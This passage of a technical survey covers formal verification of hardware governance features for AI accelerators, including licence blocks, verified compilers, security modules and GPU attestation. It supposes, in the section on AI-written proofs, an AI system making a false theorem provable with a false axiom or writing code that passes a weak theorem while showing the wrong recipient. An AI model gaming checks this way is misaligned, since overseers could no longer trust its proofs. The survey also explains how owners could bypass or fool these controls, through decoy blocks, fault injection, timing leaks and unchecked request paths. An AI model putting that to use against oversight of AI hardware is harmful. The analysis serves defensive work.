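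In Fe-Si, the licence block could be an action that runs the accelerator at full speed and adds one to the count if the licence is valid and the count is below the limit. If either check fails, a second action would select the lower speed. Hardware can compute both outcomes at once, so the compiler produces circuits for both and a selector that picks the right one.

Braibant and Chlipala tried the method on a sorting circuit and a simple processor. They proved the sorting circuit correct for every input length that is a power of two. For the processor, they proved that whenever the specification takes a step, the circuit takes the matching step. They did not prove the reverse, and the circuit can do things that the specification does not describe. The reverse matters most for a licence block, because the verifier wants to know that the circuit never does anything the rule forbids. Braibant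 and Chlipala called their work a "toy compiler" and a proof of concept, and they did not prove that the code that prints its output as Verilog is correct.

Researchers at MIT later developed two more ambitious systems in the same style, Kami and Kôika. Kami helps engineers prove large designs correct piece by piece, by showing that each part behaves like a simpler description of it and then combining the results. However, Kami relies on the ordinary Bluespec compiler to produce the RTL. Kôika uses a verified compiler to translate a core part of Bluespec into circuits, then prints the circuits as Verilog.

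Lutsig, which Andreas Lööw published in 2021, handles the next step by translating Verilog into a netlist for FPGAs, with a proof in another proof assistant, HOL4. Lööw and Magnus Myreen had already built a tool that translates HOL4 circuit descriptions into Verilog and produces a proof for each translation. Herklotz Grave and colleagues point out that the two tools together give a verified path from the HOL4 description to the netlist.

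They also hoped that Lööw's work would reduce the need to trust the unverified tools that process Vericert's output. Both projects use versions of the same definition of Verilog. But Vericert's version is in Coq and adds arrays and circuits that act on the falling edge of the clock, so joining the two proofs would take more work. Lutsig's netlists also use the building blocks of an FPGA, so an accelerator would need a version for the factory's own cell library.

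The newest work concerns FIRRTL, an intermediate language for designs written in Chisel, which engineers have used for several open-source processors. *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) verifies the compiler step that works out how many bits each wire or register needs when the engineer has not specified a width. Each assignment gives an inequality that sets a minimum width. For example, the sum of two numbers can need one bit more than the wider of them. The paper proves that if the inequalities have any solution, they have a single smallest one, and that the procedure either finds it or correctly reports that no solution exists.

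The licence block's counter shows both the value and the limits of such a proof. If the counter has *w* bits and the design adds one to it, the sum needs max(*w*, 1) + 1 bits, and no *w* is large enough to hold it. The compiler reports an error, which forces the engineer to decide what happens when the counter is full. Suppose the engineer simply drops the top bit of the sum, so that the counter wraps around. The requirement becomes

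$$w\;\geq\;\max(w,1)$$

and the smallest solution is 1. If nothing else in the design sets the width, a provably correct tool will produce a counter that returns to zero after every second operation.

Wang and colleagues compared their verified procedure with firtool, the official FIRRTL compiler. The verified procedure solved all 72 small test programs, while firtool wrongly reported errors on 11 and had not finished another after 24 hours. Both handled three real processor designs. On the largest, which has about 206,000 components of unspecified width, the verified procedure took 3.5 seconds and firtool took 8.3, so a proof need not make a tool slow. The proof does not cover the code that reads the program and writes out the inequalities, or a standard OCaml library that the procedure uses. The team had to replace three of that library's functions, which crashed on the largest design.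 Their long-term goal is a complete verified FIRRTL compiler.

| Project | What the proof covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Vericert | C to Verilog | Before printing; no inputs and no limit on ticks |
| Fe-Si | Simplified Bluespec to RTL | Before printing |
| Kami | Designs in a Bluespec-like language | Before the Bluespec compiler |
| Kôika | Core Bluespec to a circuit | Before printing |
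| Lutsig | Verilog to an FPGA netlist | Before placement and routing |
| FIRRTL (Wang and colleagues) | Choice of bit widths | All other steps of the compiler |

### Checking each translation instead of the tool

Chip companies rarely use verified compilers. They run an equivalence checker on each design instead. To compare RTL with a netlist, the checker first pairs the registers in one with the registers in the other. For each pair, it takes the logic that computes the next value, *f* in the RTL and *g* in the netlist, and looks for an input on which they differ:

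$$\exists x:\quad f(x)\neq g(x)$$

A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, does the search. If it proves that no such input exists for any pair of registers or any output, and the two registers in each pair start with the same value, the two circuits agree at every tick. The solver analyzes all inputs at once instead of trying them one by one, so it can find a difference that only one 128-bit number would trigger.

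For an AI accelerator, checking that the netlist matches the RTL is more practical than using a verified compiler, because the check works with the commercial tools that chip makers already use. The verifier needs the RTL, the netlist and a description of each gate, but not the synthesis tool's source code. The check covers only one design, so engineers must repeat it whenever the design changes.

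Comparing C with RTL is harder because a C program has no clock and its variables need not correspond to registers. Catapult, a commercial high-level synthesis tool, checks the hardware against the C program by trying to match their states. According to Herklotz Grave and colleagues, an expert may have to adjust the C program several times before the check succeeds.

Engineers also rewrite C programs by hand before synthesis to make the hardware faster, which can introduce errors. *Formal Verification of Source-to-Source Transformations for High-Level Synthesis* (Tucker, 2025) describes a checker that compares the original program with the rewritten one. It follows the steps of each program and builds a graph of how every output depends on the inputs. If the graphs match, after allowing for differences such as the order of an addition, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise the checker returns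 "unknown". The method requires that no branch depends on the input data. Matrix multiplication usually meets this condition, and the arithmetic inside a licence block's signature check might, but the whole block does not because it branches on whether the licence is valid.

An equivalence checker is a large program and can have bugs too, the most dangerous being those that make it declare two circuits equivalent when they are not. Herklotz Grave and colleagues note that the checking methods for high-level synthesis often lack a machine-checked proof, or have a proof that is not tied to the actual program. In 2020 Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su reported dozens of bugs in two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4, most of which made the solver give a wrong answer. Those bugs were in the parts that handle arithmetic and text, and hardware checks mostly use other parts, so they don't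 show how often hardware checkers are wrong.

One remedy is to have the solver output a proof of its result, which a much smaller program can check. Other researchers have built solvers with machine-checked proofs of correctness, although Wang and colleagues consider the leading general-purpose solvers currently too complicated to verify. The licence block is small and needs only a modest solver, so a verified check of its RTL against its netlist looks achievable with existing methods. The part of the checker that reads the two files would still need review.

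### From the netlist to the layout

None of these verified compilers produces a layout that a factory could make a chip from. Lutsig comes closest, but it stops at a netlist for FPGAs. Chip makers have commercial programs for the remaining checks. One rebuilds the circuit from the transistors and wires in the layout and compares it with the netlist. It can catch a missing or misplaced connection, but the verifier has to trust it, just as they would have to trust an unverified equivalence checker.

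Timing is the largest gap. In the mathematical definitions of RTL, every register takes its new value at the tick, and the logic between registers takes no time. Real gates and wires are slower. For a signal that travels from one register to another, the layout must satisfy

$$t_{\text{register}}+t_{\text{logic}}+t_{\text{setup}}\;\leq\;T$$

where the terms on the left are the time the first register takes to release its value, the delay through gates and wires, and the time for which the value must be steady before the second register can store it. *T* is the time between ticks, which is one nanosecond for a clock of a billion ticks per second. If the signal that a licence has run out takes 1.1 nanoseconds to arrive, the switch may store the old value. The proof about the RTL would still be valid, but the chip would not behave like the RTL.

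Engineers use timing analysis programs to check this inequality for every path. The delays come from the factory's measurements and models, and they change with temperature and supply voltage, both of which a dishonest owner can alter. A signal that passes between parts of the chip with different clocks can also change just as a register is storing it. The register can then stay between 0 and 1 for a while, which the definitions above don't allow for.

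Even if the timing is right, an attacker could cut off the copies of the licence block if they sit together in a corner instead of among the accelerator's circuits. A proof about the netlist cannot rule this out, because a netlist lists connections but not positions. The layout audit that Petrie calls for would have to check the copies' positions too.

Memories usually enter a design as finished blocks from a supplier. The proof uses a simple description of how a memory behaves, and the verifier must trust that the supplier's block matches it. Vericert relies on the synthesis tool to replace its memory code with a real memory block, which the tool does only if the code follows one of a few exact patterns. Vericert's Verilog also gives each register a starting value of zero. An FPGA can load starting values during configuration, but the registers of an ordinary chip may hold anything at power-on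 unless a reset signal clears them. Without that reset, a licence block could start with a very large allowance instead of the zero assumed in the proof.

The proofs don't cover analogue circuits either, such as the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the noise source for the random number generator. In a proof about digital logic, a random number is an input that could have any value, but Petrie's nonces must also never repeat. Engineers have to measure the noise on finished chips, and an attacker who cools the chip or disturbs its power supply may be able to reduce the noise.

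### Why a correct circuit can still leak secrets or fail under attack

A translation can preserve every result and still reveal a secret. Suppose a chip protects its test access with a 16-byte code. To be safe, the program compares all 16 bytes before it answers. An optimising tool might produce a circuit that stops at the first wrong byte, since the answer is the same. The circuit's running time would then reveal how many leading bytes were right. An attacker could find the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2<sup>128</sup>. A theorem like Vericert's allows this change because it does not compare running times.

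Fe-Si's theorem does compare the two descriptions tick by tick, so it would expose such a change in timing. It does not cover power consumption or radio emissions, which can also depend on a secret. This gap matters for location checks and attestation, which need a private key in the chip, but much less for Petrie's 2025 licence block, which doesn't contain one.

Compiler theorems also assume that every gate works. If an attacker disturbs the voltage and flips the register that selects full speed, the accelerator runs without a licence even though the design is correct. Duplicate circuits would help, but a verified compiler may merge them, just as an ordinary synthesis tool may merge Petrie's redundant counters. One of Fe-Si's proved optimisations removes repeated calculations, so it would remove a duplicate licence comparison.

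A proof of fault resistance must state which faults the attacker can cause, for example a change to any one register in any one clock cycle, and show that the licence rule still holds under those faults. It should also cover the final netlist, after any such merging.

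## Proofs about the security block: how small the trusted part can be

Proving every circuit in an AI accelerator correct would cost far more than a chip maker is likely to pay. A more modest plan is to put everything that enforces the governance rule into one small block, prove that block correct, and design the chip so that faults elsewhere cannot break the rule.

### The case for a small block

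*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG study (2025) argues that the guard processor can be much simpler than the accelerator because its speed matters less. Its designers can publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets, so outsiders can search it for backdoors. The parties to an agreement could also buy guard processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all three and accept the majority result, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not decide the outcome.

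Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study for the research institute RAND. The security experts among them often favoured hardware security modules, which are devices or regions of a chip used only for security, because a single-purpose part is easier to secure. But one of them said that researchers had broken such modules whenever they got hold of them. A small block therefore still needs thorough checking, even though it is easier to check than a large one.

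David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as Davidad, thinks formal verification can produce software with no exploitable bugs. In his talk *flexHEG*, he said this had been shown by HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2017. The project's teams rebuilt the software of a small drone and of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. On the helicopter, a verified kernel isolated the camera software from the flight controls. DARPA gave a team of professional attackers control of the camera software, and they could crash it but could not reach the flight controls.

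This is good evidence about software attacks, but it does not support a claim as broad as Davidad's, because HACMS verified selected components and made assumptions about the rest. The attackers also could not open the computer and probe its circuits, which the owner of an accelerator can do. Davidad himself is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack.

### What people have proved about comparable systems

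The helicopter's kernel was seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory and what each program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof in 2009. They proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The theorem has the same form as Vericert's, with the specification in place of the source program. The code has about 8,700 lines, and the proof has about 200,000. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code, and nearly half of that time went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

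The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the processor were correct. Later proofs covered seL4's compiled code on certain processors, and showed that programs running on seL4 can read or change each other's data only with permission. They still assumed that the processor was correct.

Work at MIT on hardware security modules comes closer to what a licence block needs, because it covers the circuit as well as the software. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) presented a system called Knox and used it to verify three simple modules, including a token that produces six-digit login codes.

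Such a token could give the right codes and still leak its secret. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a software example in which an implementation passes an ordinary correctness proof but reveals the receiver's full status to a sender, which the specification never allows.

Knox therefore proves a stronger property. Suppose an attacker can set every input wire of the device and read every output wire at every clock tick. The attacker gets either the real device or an imitation. The imitation contains a program called an emulator, which does not know the device's secrets. It can only send ordinary commands to the specification and see the answers. If some emulator can imitate the device so well that no attacker can tell the difference, the wires reveal nothing beyond those answers. In symbols:

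$$\exists e:\quad \bigl(M_i,\;d[M_i]\bigr)\;\approx\;\bigl(e[M_s],\;M_s\bigr)$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub>* is the circuit, *M<sub>s</sub>* is the specification and *e* is the emulator. The driver, *d*, describes how an honest computer turns commands into signals on the wires. Each pair lists the two ways to use the device, first through the raw wires and then through ordinary commands. The sign ≈ means no sequence of inputs can distinguish the two sides.

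The circuit that stops comparing a test-access code at the first wrong byte would fail the proof, because the emulator does not have the code and so cannot stop at the same byte. The proofs also found ordinary bugs. In one module, uninitialised wires could send a circuit a stray command at power-on if they happened to hold a particular value, a case that tests would rarely trigger.

Knox could not handle public-key signatures, which the licence block needs, because the mathematics of a signature and the circuit's behaviour were too far apart for the solver to connect in one step. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, a system that solves this problem by describing the device at five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, C, assembly and the circuit. Parfait proves the property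 between each pair of neighbouring levels, and a general theorem then shows that it holds between the specification and the circuit.

They used Parfait to verify a module that signs certificates. It runs on Ibex, a small open-source processor.

| | seL4 (2009) | Knox login token | Parfait signing module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8,700 lines of C | 360 lines | 2,300 lines |
| Hardware | Not covered | 2,950 lines | 13,500 lines |
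| Specification | About 4,900 lines | 10 lines, plus the standard login algorithm | 40 lines, plus standard cryptography |
| Timing leaks | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Physical attacks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The final check of the signing module took 80 hours on one processor core. Once the system existed, moving the software to a different processor took a developer two hours, and writing and verifying a second application also took two hours.

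The guarantee has limits that matter for a licence block. It covers Ibex only when running this program, so a firmware update needs a new proof. The team changed Ibex slightly, removing one kind of reset and replacing the multiplier. The proof covers the hardware only down to its Verilog code. It relies on several tools, including CompCert and a solver, and on a pen-and-paper argument that joins the machine-checked parts. The verified module is slow, producing 1.1 signatures per second compared with about 13 for two commercial modules, though a licence block would rarely need to check more than one signature.

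Another gap is that Knox's definition rules out true random number generators, which Petrie's nonces depend on. The definition assumes that the specification always gives the same answer to the same sequence of commands. Zhao (2024), in an MIT thesis, proposed an extended definition for modules that contain these generators.

Other researchers have reduced the number of tools that a verifier has to trust. In 2021 Andres Erbsen and colleagues verified a small computer that switches a light on or off when it receives a network packet. One theorem, proved in Coq, covers the program, its compiler and a processor designed in Kami. It shows that the processor's inputs and outputs always follow the specification. As with other Kami designs, the verifier still has to trust the Bluespec compiler.

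### OpenTitan, Caliptra and Nvidia's security processor

Ibex comes from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google and others develop with the non-profit company lowRISC. Parfait's proofs do not verify OpenTitan as a whole, because the team used only a modified Ibex, combined with about 500 lines of its own hardware code. OpenTitan has many other parts, including cryptographic circuits, memory controllers and alarms, and its engineers use commercial tools to prove selected properties of some of them. In 2025 Louis-Emile Ploix and colleagues proved that a variant of Ibex with extra memory protection follows its instruction-set specification whenever it reads or writes memory. No proof of the complete chip appears to have been published.

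Caliptra is closer to the accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it to give data-center chips a common open-source root of trust, which a chip maker builds into the main chip. The published design includes formal checks of several cryptographic circuits. The checks show that these circuits compute their functions correctly, but not that Caliptra's firmware uses them properly or that the rest of the chip responds correctly to Caliptra.

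There is less evidence about Nvidia's own security processors. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores, and that the security logic on them "appears to be formally verified". Nvidia has said it writes some security firmware in SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. Engineers often use those tools to prove that a program never makes errors such as writing past the end of an array. Such a proof rules out many attacks, but it is much weaker than a proof that the firmware enforces a licence.

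Some of these cores form the GPU System Processor, which can access everything in the GPU. This access would be useful for a governance feature, but it also makes any flaw in the processor more dangerous. Baker and colleagues point out that the processor has broader duties than a security module, and conclude that leading AI chips lack such a module.

### A specification for the licence block

The specification of Parfait's signing module is a good model for the licence block. It lists what the module stores and what each command does. It also includes a 64-bit counter and specifies that the module does not sign once the counter reaches its maximum.

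Petrie's 2025 licence block has to remember two things, its allowance *a* and its current nonce *n*. At power-on, *a* is zero. The block responds to two commands:

$$\text{Load}(L):\quad \text{if } V(L,n),\ \text{set } a\leftarrow a+\ell(L)\ \text{and}\ n\leftarrow n';\ \text{otherwise change nothing}$$

$$\text{Run}:\quad \text{if } a>0,\ \text{set } a\leftarrow a-1\ \text{and permit};\ \text{otherwise refuse}$$

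*V*(*L*, *n*) is true if the regulator signed licence *L* for nonce *n*. *ℓ*(*L*) is the number of operations the licence grants, and *n′* is a new nonce.

The rule follows from a simple equation. Let *P* be the number of operations the block has permitted since power-on, and *G* the total it has added from licences. Then, at all times,

$$P+a=G$$

All three numbers start at zero. A valid licence adds the same amount to *a* and *G*. A permitted operation adds one to *P* and takes one from *a*. A refused command changes nothing. Since *a* is never negative, *P* can never exceed *G*.

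Register overflow is less dangerous here than in the block that counts up. If adding a licence made *a* wrap around to a small number, the owner would lose part of the allowance, but *P* would still not exceed *G*. A fair specification would require the block to refuse any licence that would make *a* overflow.

If the block accepts the same licence twice, *G* rises twice, so the equation holds even though the owner has cheated. *G* should therefore count each licence from the regulator only once. Proving the equation under that definition requires assuming that nonces never repeat, even after the chip loses power.

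Existing methods look sufficient to prove the block itself correct. Parfait verified a module that contains a whole processor and implements a public-key signature and a counter. The harder questions concern the block's connections to the rest of the chip.

### What a correct block can miss

The specification assumes that the accelerator sends a Run command for every operation, but a single instruction on a modern accelerator can perform thousands of multiplications. If the accelerator sends one Run command for every thousand operations, a licence for 10<sup>19</sup> operations allows 10<sup>22</sup>, even though the block meets its specification.

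The accelerator may also have a path that bypasses the security block. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, found a similar weakness in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia. They used language models to plan an attack on the circuit that passes settings to the accelerator's other units, then simulated the attack. The circuit accepted all 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. It delivered 30 to working units and one to an unused address.

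A chip designer can block unauthorised requests before they reach this circuit, so Hasan and colleagues do not call this a vulnerability in every chip that uses NVDLA. But if a licence block slowed the accelerator by changing one of these settings, anyone who could send a request to the same circuit could change it back, and a proof about the licence block would not reveal the problem.

Baker and colleagues warn that even with an open-source root of trust, the verifier must confirm that the chip depends on it. In the extreme case, a dishonest designer could include a perfect copy of a verified licence block as a decoy, with its output wire unconnected. The block would answer every challenge correctly and sign truthful reports about its own code, but the accelerator would run regardless of its output.

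An inspector can expose a crude decoy by withholding licences from a chip and seeing whether it stops. This test would not catch a designer who connected the block but added a secret way to disconnect it later.

### Proving that nothing goes around the block

To rule out a bypass, a verifier has to prove something about the accelerator as well. In the simplest approach, the block controls each arithmetic unit directly. Let *r* be the register that holds the unit's result, and *g* the block's permission signal. The property is

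$$g(t)=0\;\Rightarrow\;r(t+1)=r(t)$$

The unit cannot store a new result without permission. A solver can prove this from the few gates in front of the register, whatever the rest of the accelerator does. Petrie's plan to spread thousands of blocks through the chip suits this kind of proof because each block needs only a short proof about its surroundings.

The proof does not show whether the chip contains other arithmetic units. To find out, the verifier needs the netlist of the whole accelerator, or at least enough of the layout to show that the uncontrolled areas are too small to do much computing. The check for false counts has the same limit. A solver can prove that each unit sends a Run command whenever it stores a result, but only for units the verifier knows about.

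A more general method is an information-flow proof, which shows that one signal cannot influence another. The usual property is noninterference. Cheang (2023), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Secure Information Flow for Hardware Platforms*, describes it as a comparison of two runs of the same system. For a chip whose allowance is used up, it could read:

$$\forall p,x,y:\quad \mathrm{Out}(p,x)=\mathrm{Out}(p,y)$$

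Here *x* and *y* are two sets of workload data, such as numbers to be multiplied, and *p* is everything else the chip receives. "Out" is everything the owner can observe. If the output is the same whatever the data, the chip cannot have done any useful work on it. This covers every path at once, including hidden arithmetic units, provided they appear in the netlist.

However, the property is often too strict. A chip without a licence may still need to copy its memory to disk so the owner doesn't lose work. Copying makes the output depend on the data, so engineers would have to write an exception, and each exception could allow some unlicensed computing. The property also fails for a block that slows the accelerator instead of stopping it, because a slowed accelerator still computes. The verifier would then need a proof of how much work the chip can do, which is harder to produce.

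Information-flow proofs have to cover much of the accelerator as well as the security block, because data can travel through the memory controllers, the network links, the instruction scheduler and the test access. Designs of this size are hard for solvers to handle, and Cheang developed ways to combine proofs about separate components.

Including these parts in the proof does not require the verifier to trust their designers, because if the solver shows that a netlist has no bypass, that result holds whether or not the designers were honest. But the maker has to disclose the netlist, and the finished chip has to match it everywhere the proof covers. A small block therefore reduces how much of the design people must specify and prove in detail, but it reduces the chip area that must match the design by much less.

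Petrie and Aarne propose avoiding part of this problem by routing all data into and out of the accelerator through the guard processor. The verifier could then treat the accelerator as a black box, but would have to establish that no other route exists.

### How much a small block can do

A licence block can be tiny because it only checks signatures and counts. Other governance features have to check what the accelerator is doing. To confirm that a training run used the declared data and code, for example, a guard processor needs access to the workload and enough computing power to repeat some of it.

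Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guard processor should be able to recheck one of the accelerator's main computing units. They count 192 of these units on a chip from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, so the guard would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The data-center version has closer to 150 active units, but this hardly changes the argument.

Rechecking such a small share can still work if the owner cannot predict which unit the guard will check next. An owner who falsified 1,000 separate results would escape detection with probability (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.5%.

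But 1/192 of a Blackwell chip still performs on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. Parfait's version of Ibex runs at 100 million clock ticks per second and executes at most about one instruction per tick, so it is around 100,000 times slower. Athalye and colleagues say their methods would need new ideas to cover fast processors that execute instructions out of order. A guard processor could avoid out-of-order execution by using many simple arithmetic units, but a proof at that scale would go well beyond the published ones.

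Designers could split the guard in two. A small part, proved correct, would hold the keys, check signatures and control the gate, while a larger, unproved part would repeat the calculations. If an information-flow proof showed that the larger part had no access to the keys, a bug there could not leak them. But the bug could still make the guard approve a false claim, so the verifier would have to trust the larger part's results or compare them with those of other guards.

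Frequent rule changes can also make the guard harder to verify. Petrie and Aarne want authorised parties to be able to update the rules that the guard enforces, and Davidad suggests that this could happen as often as every ten minutes. New code would need a new proof, and the Parfait signing module took 80 hours to check. A guard could still accept frequent updates if they changed only numbers, such as a limit on computing, and the original proof covered every permitted value.

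### What AI-written proofs change

Much of the cost of formal verification has been skilled labour. seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. Baker and colleagues expect AI to help reduce this cost, and Davidad expects proofs to become much cheaper. Writing proofs is a suitable task for AI because the proof checker rejects a wrong or dishonest proof, whoever wrote it.

By 2025 language models could do some of this work. In September of that year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave them thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, a general proof assistant. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most of the tasks were short programs, so the results are weak evidence of how well models would handle a proof that covers a processor, its firmware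 and its timing.

For hardware, Hasan and colleagues describe many systems that use language models to write properties for a solver to check, find bugs or suggest repairs. They warn that the results need support from simulation or formal proof. A language model can write a property that is true but irrelevant, and the solver will confirm it. Even if language models make proofs easier to write, the solver still has to check them, and that checking accounted for the signing module's 80 hours.

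Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, suggest that people could review theorem statements instead of reading generated code. They developed a way to run programs verified in Rocq on small devices, and tested it with an app that signs transactions on a Ledger hardware wallet, which protects the keys to cryptocurrency. They proved properties of the code that reads each transaction. The proofs assume the cryptographic functions as axioms, and do not cover the compiler or the code that operates the screen and buttons. A reviewer would have to read the axioms as carefully as the theorems, because an AI system could make a false theorem provable by adding a false axiom.

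One of the theorems shows why their statements need scrutiny. The app splits a transaction into four fields, including the recipient and the amount. The theorem states that the four fields, joined in order, equal the original data, so the app loses and reorders nothing. But a program that put the boundary between the recipient and the amount one byte too late would also satisfy it, and the user would see the wrong recipient and amount. An AI system that had to satisfy only this theorem could produce such a program, and the checker would accept it.

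The licence block raises similar questions, such as whether multiplying 8-bit numbers should count as much as multiplying 16-bit numbers, and whether a chip with a faulty counter should stop or keep running. The regulator and the owner have different interests in the answers. An AI system could draft a specification and list cases where it gives surprising results, but the parties would still have to agree on which results they want. Negotiating a few dozen lines of specification could take rival governments longer than proving that a circuit satisfies them.

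## Attestation: what a signed report proves and how deployed systems have held up

Even with an agreed specification and a proved design, an inspector still needs to know what a particular chip in a distant data center is running. The usual way to find out without a visit is attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its identity and loaded code. Chip makers already sell attestation in ordinary servers and AI accelerators as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that hosts the machine. Because these products are on the market, researchers have been able to attack them, which they cannot yet do for most governance features.

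### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Nvidia publishes few details of how its GPUs perform attestation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for the H100, partly by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver, the program that the rest of the computer uses to control it.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on each GPU. Nvidia also signs a certificate that links the matching public key to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

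When the GPU starts, it loads its firmware in stages. Under secure boot, each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next one before running it. The GPU also measures its firmware and settings by computing a hash of each component, a short number that changes if any bit of the component changes. It combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to create a second pair of keys, the attestation keys, so different firmware gives different keys. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation keys with the factory key.

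Next the verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The GPU puts this number and 64 measurements into a report and signs it with the private attestation key. The owner cannot save a good report and send it again later, because it would contain the wrong number.

The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. Finally, it downloads Nvidia's signed lists of expected measurements and compares them with the report. In symbols:

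$$\text{Accept}\iff \mathrm{Chain}(A)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{Ver}_A(\sigma;\,n,m_1,\dots,m_{64})\;\wedge\;\forall i:\;m_i\in R_i$$

Here *A* is the public attestation key, and Chain(*A*) is true if the key's certificates are valid and unrevoked. Ver checks the signature *σ* on the challenge *n* and the measurements *m<sub>i</sub>*. *R<sub>i</sub>* is the set of values Nvidia allows for *m<sub>i</sub>*.

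### What the verifier can conclude

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the private attestation key after the verifier chose the challenge. To conclude that a particular chip is running the agreed firmware, the verifier must also assume that the key exists only inside that chip, that the measurements describe the code that ran, and that nothing has changed since.

Even if all this holds, the measurements cover only firmware and settings, because a chip can hash a program but not its own transistors. If the factory added a hardware Trojan to the licence block, Nvidia's normal process would still burn a genuine key into the altered chip, and every measurement would match its expected value because the firmware is unchanged. The verifier would accept the report and would need a physical inspection to discover that the circuit differs from its published design.

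Attestation can similarly miss faults in the firmware itself. An attacker who takes control through a bug after start-up does not change the hashes the GPU has already recorded. If the bug is in the code that takes the measurements or signs the report, the attacker may be able to insert whatever values the verifier expects. Secure boot does not block the faulty firmware, because Nvidia signed it.

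The verifier also relies on Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia installs the keys, writes the firmware, publishes the expected measurements and runs the revocation server. A foreign government that receives a valid report learns that the chip loaded the firmware Nvidia expects. If the source code were public and the builds reproducible, the government could compute the expected measurements itself, but most of this code is closed.

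Gu and colleagues could not confirm which of the GPU's internal processors produces the report, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents named another. With confidential mode on, they also read all of the H100's control registers that the host can address, about 4.2 million locations. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what each of them does. They saw no proof of a weakness in these registers, but an outsider cannot rule one out.

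Most governance rules concern the workload, and the GPU's report contains little about it. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne points out that confidential computing also lets outsiders verify the code inside the protected environment. But a hash only identifies a program, so someone must still work out what the program does. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem when the owner may have disguised the code, even if the verifier trusts the system software.

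A usage record is also only as reliable as the counter that produces it. The H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and that they are accessible through firmware. A signature on such a count would show which chip it came from, but not whether someone had changed the count before it was signed.

The owner may also send no report at all. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, because whoever runs the host can always switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement would also need a procedure for broken chips, or owners could blame every missing report on hardware failure.

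### Formal proofs of attestation

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues presented VRASED in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018). They believe it was the first attestation system with a formally verified implementation. They built it for the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller found in products such as utility meters, with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory.

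In VRASED, the device and the verifier share a secret key, *K*. The device answers a challenge *n* with

$$r=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(n,M)$$

where *M* is the contents of the memory under test, and HMAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The verifier computes the same value for the memory it expects and compares the two. Because the device reads its memory after the challenge arrives, the reply can expose malware that arrived after start-up, which a hash recorded at loading would miss.

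A small hardware module protects the key by watching the processor's signals. One of its rules, slightly simplified, is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathrm{read}(K)\wedge \mathrm{PC}\notin \mathrm{Att}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{reset}\bigr)$$

**G** means "at every moment", PC is the address of the current instruction, and Att is the region of memory that holds the attestation code. If any other code tries to read the key, the module resets the device. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, to confirm rules like this one. They then proved that the rules together imply that the whole scheme is secure.

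The work exposed flaws in earlier designs. SMART, for example, relied on the device disabling interrupts instantly, but there was a short gap in which an attacker could have obtained the key. TrustLite could miss malware that moved around in memory during the check.

The proof rests on five assumptions about the processor and two about the compiler. One of the processor assumptions is that the program counter always holds the address of the current instruction. A Trojan that read the key while the counter showed a permitted address would violate this assumption, and the proof would no longer apply to that chip. The proof also does not cover physical attacks. The shared key is another problem for rival governments, because a verifier who knows *K* can fabricate a device's replies. Nvidia's signatures avoid this because the verifier needs only the public key.

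No comparable proof covers a whole GPU, but researchers have analysed SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices that the H100 uses to set up its encrypted session with the driver. Cas Cremers, Alexander Dax and Aurora Naska published formal models of SPDM in 2023 and proved many of its intended properties. In later work they found that an attacker could combine two of its modes to defeat authentication, and the maintainers of the reference software fixed the flaw. These proofs assume that private keys stay private and that each device follows the protocol, so they do not cover an owner who has extracted a key.

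### What Nvidia's confidential computing covers

An Nvidia GPU needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to provide confidential computing. These technologies encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the host's administrators cannot read it. On Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after Hopper, the verifier checks both a CPU report on the virtual machine and a GPU report. The GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

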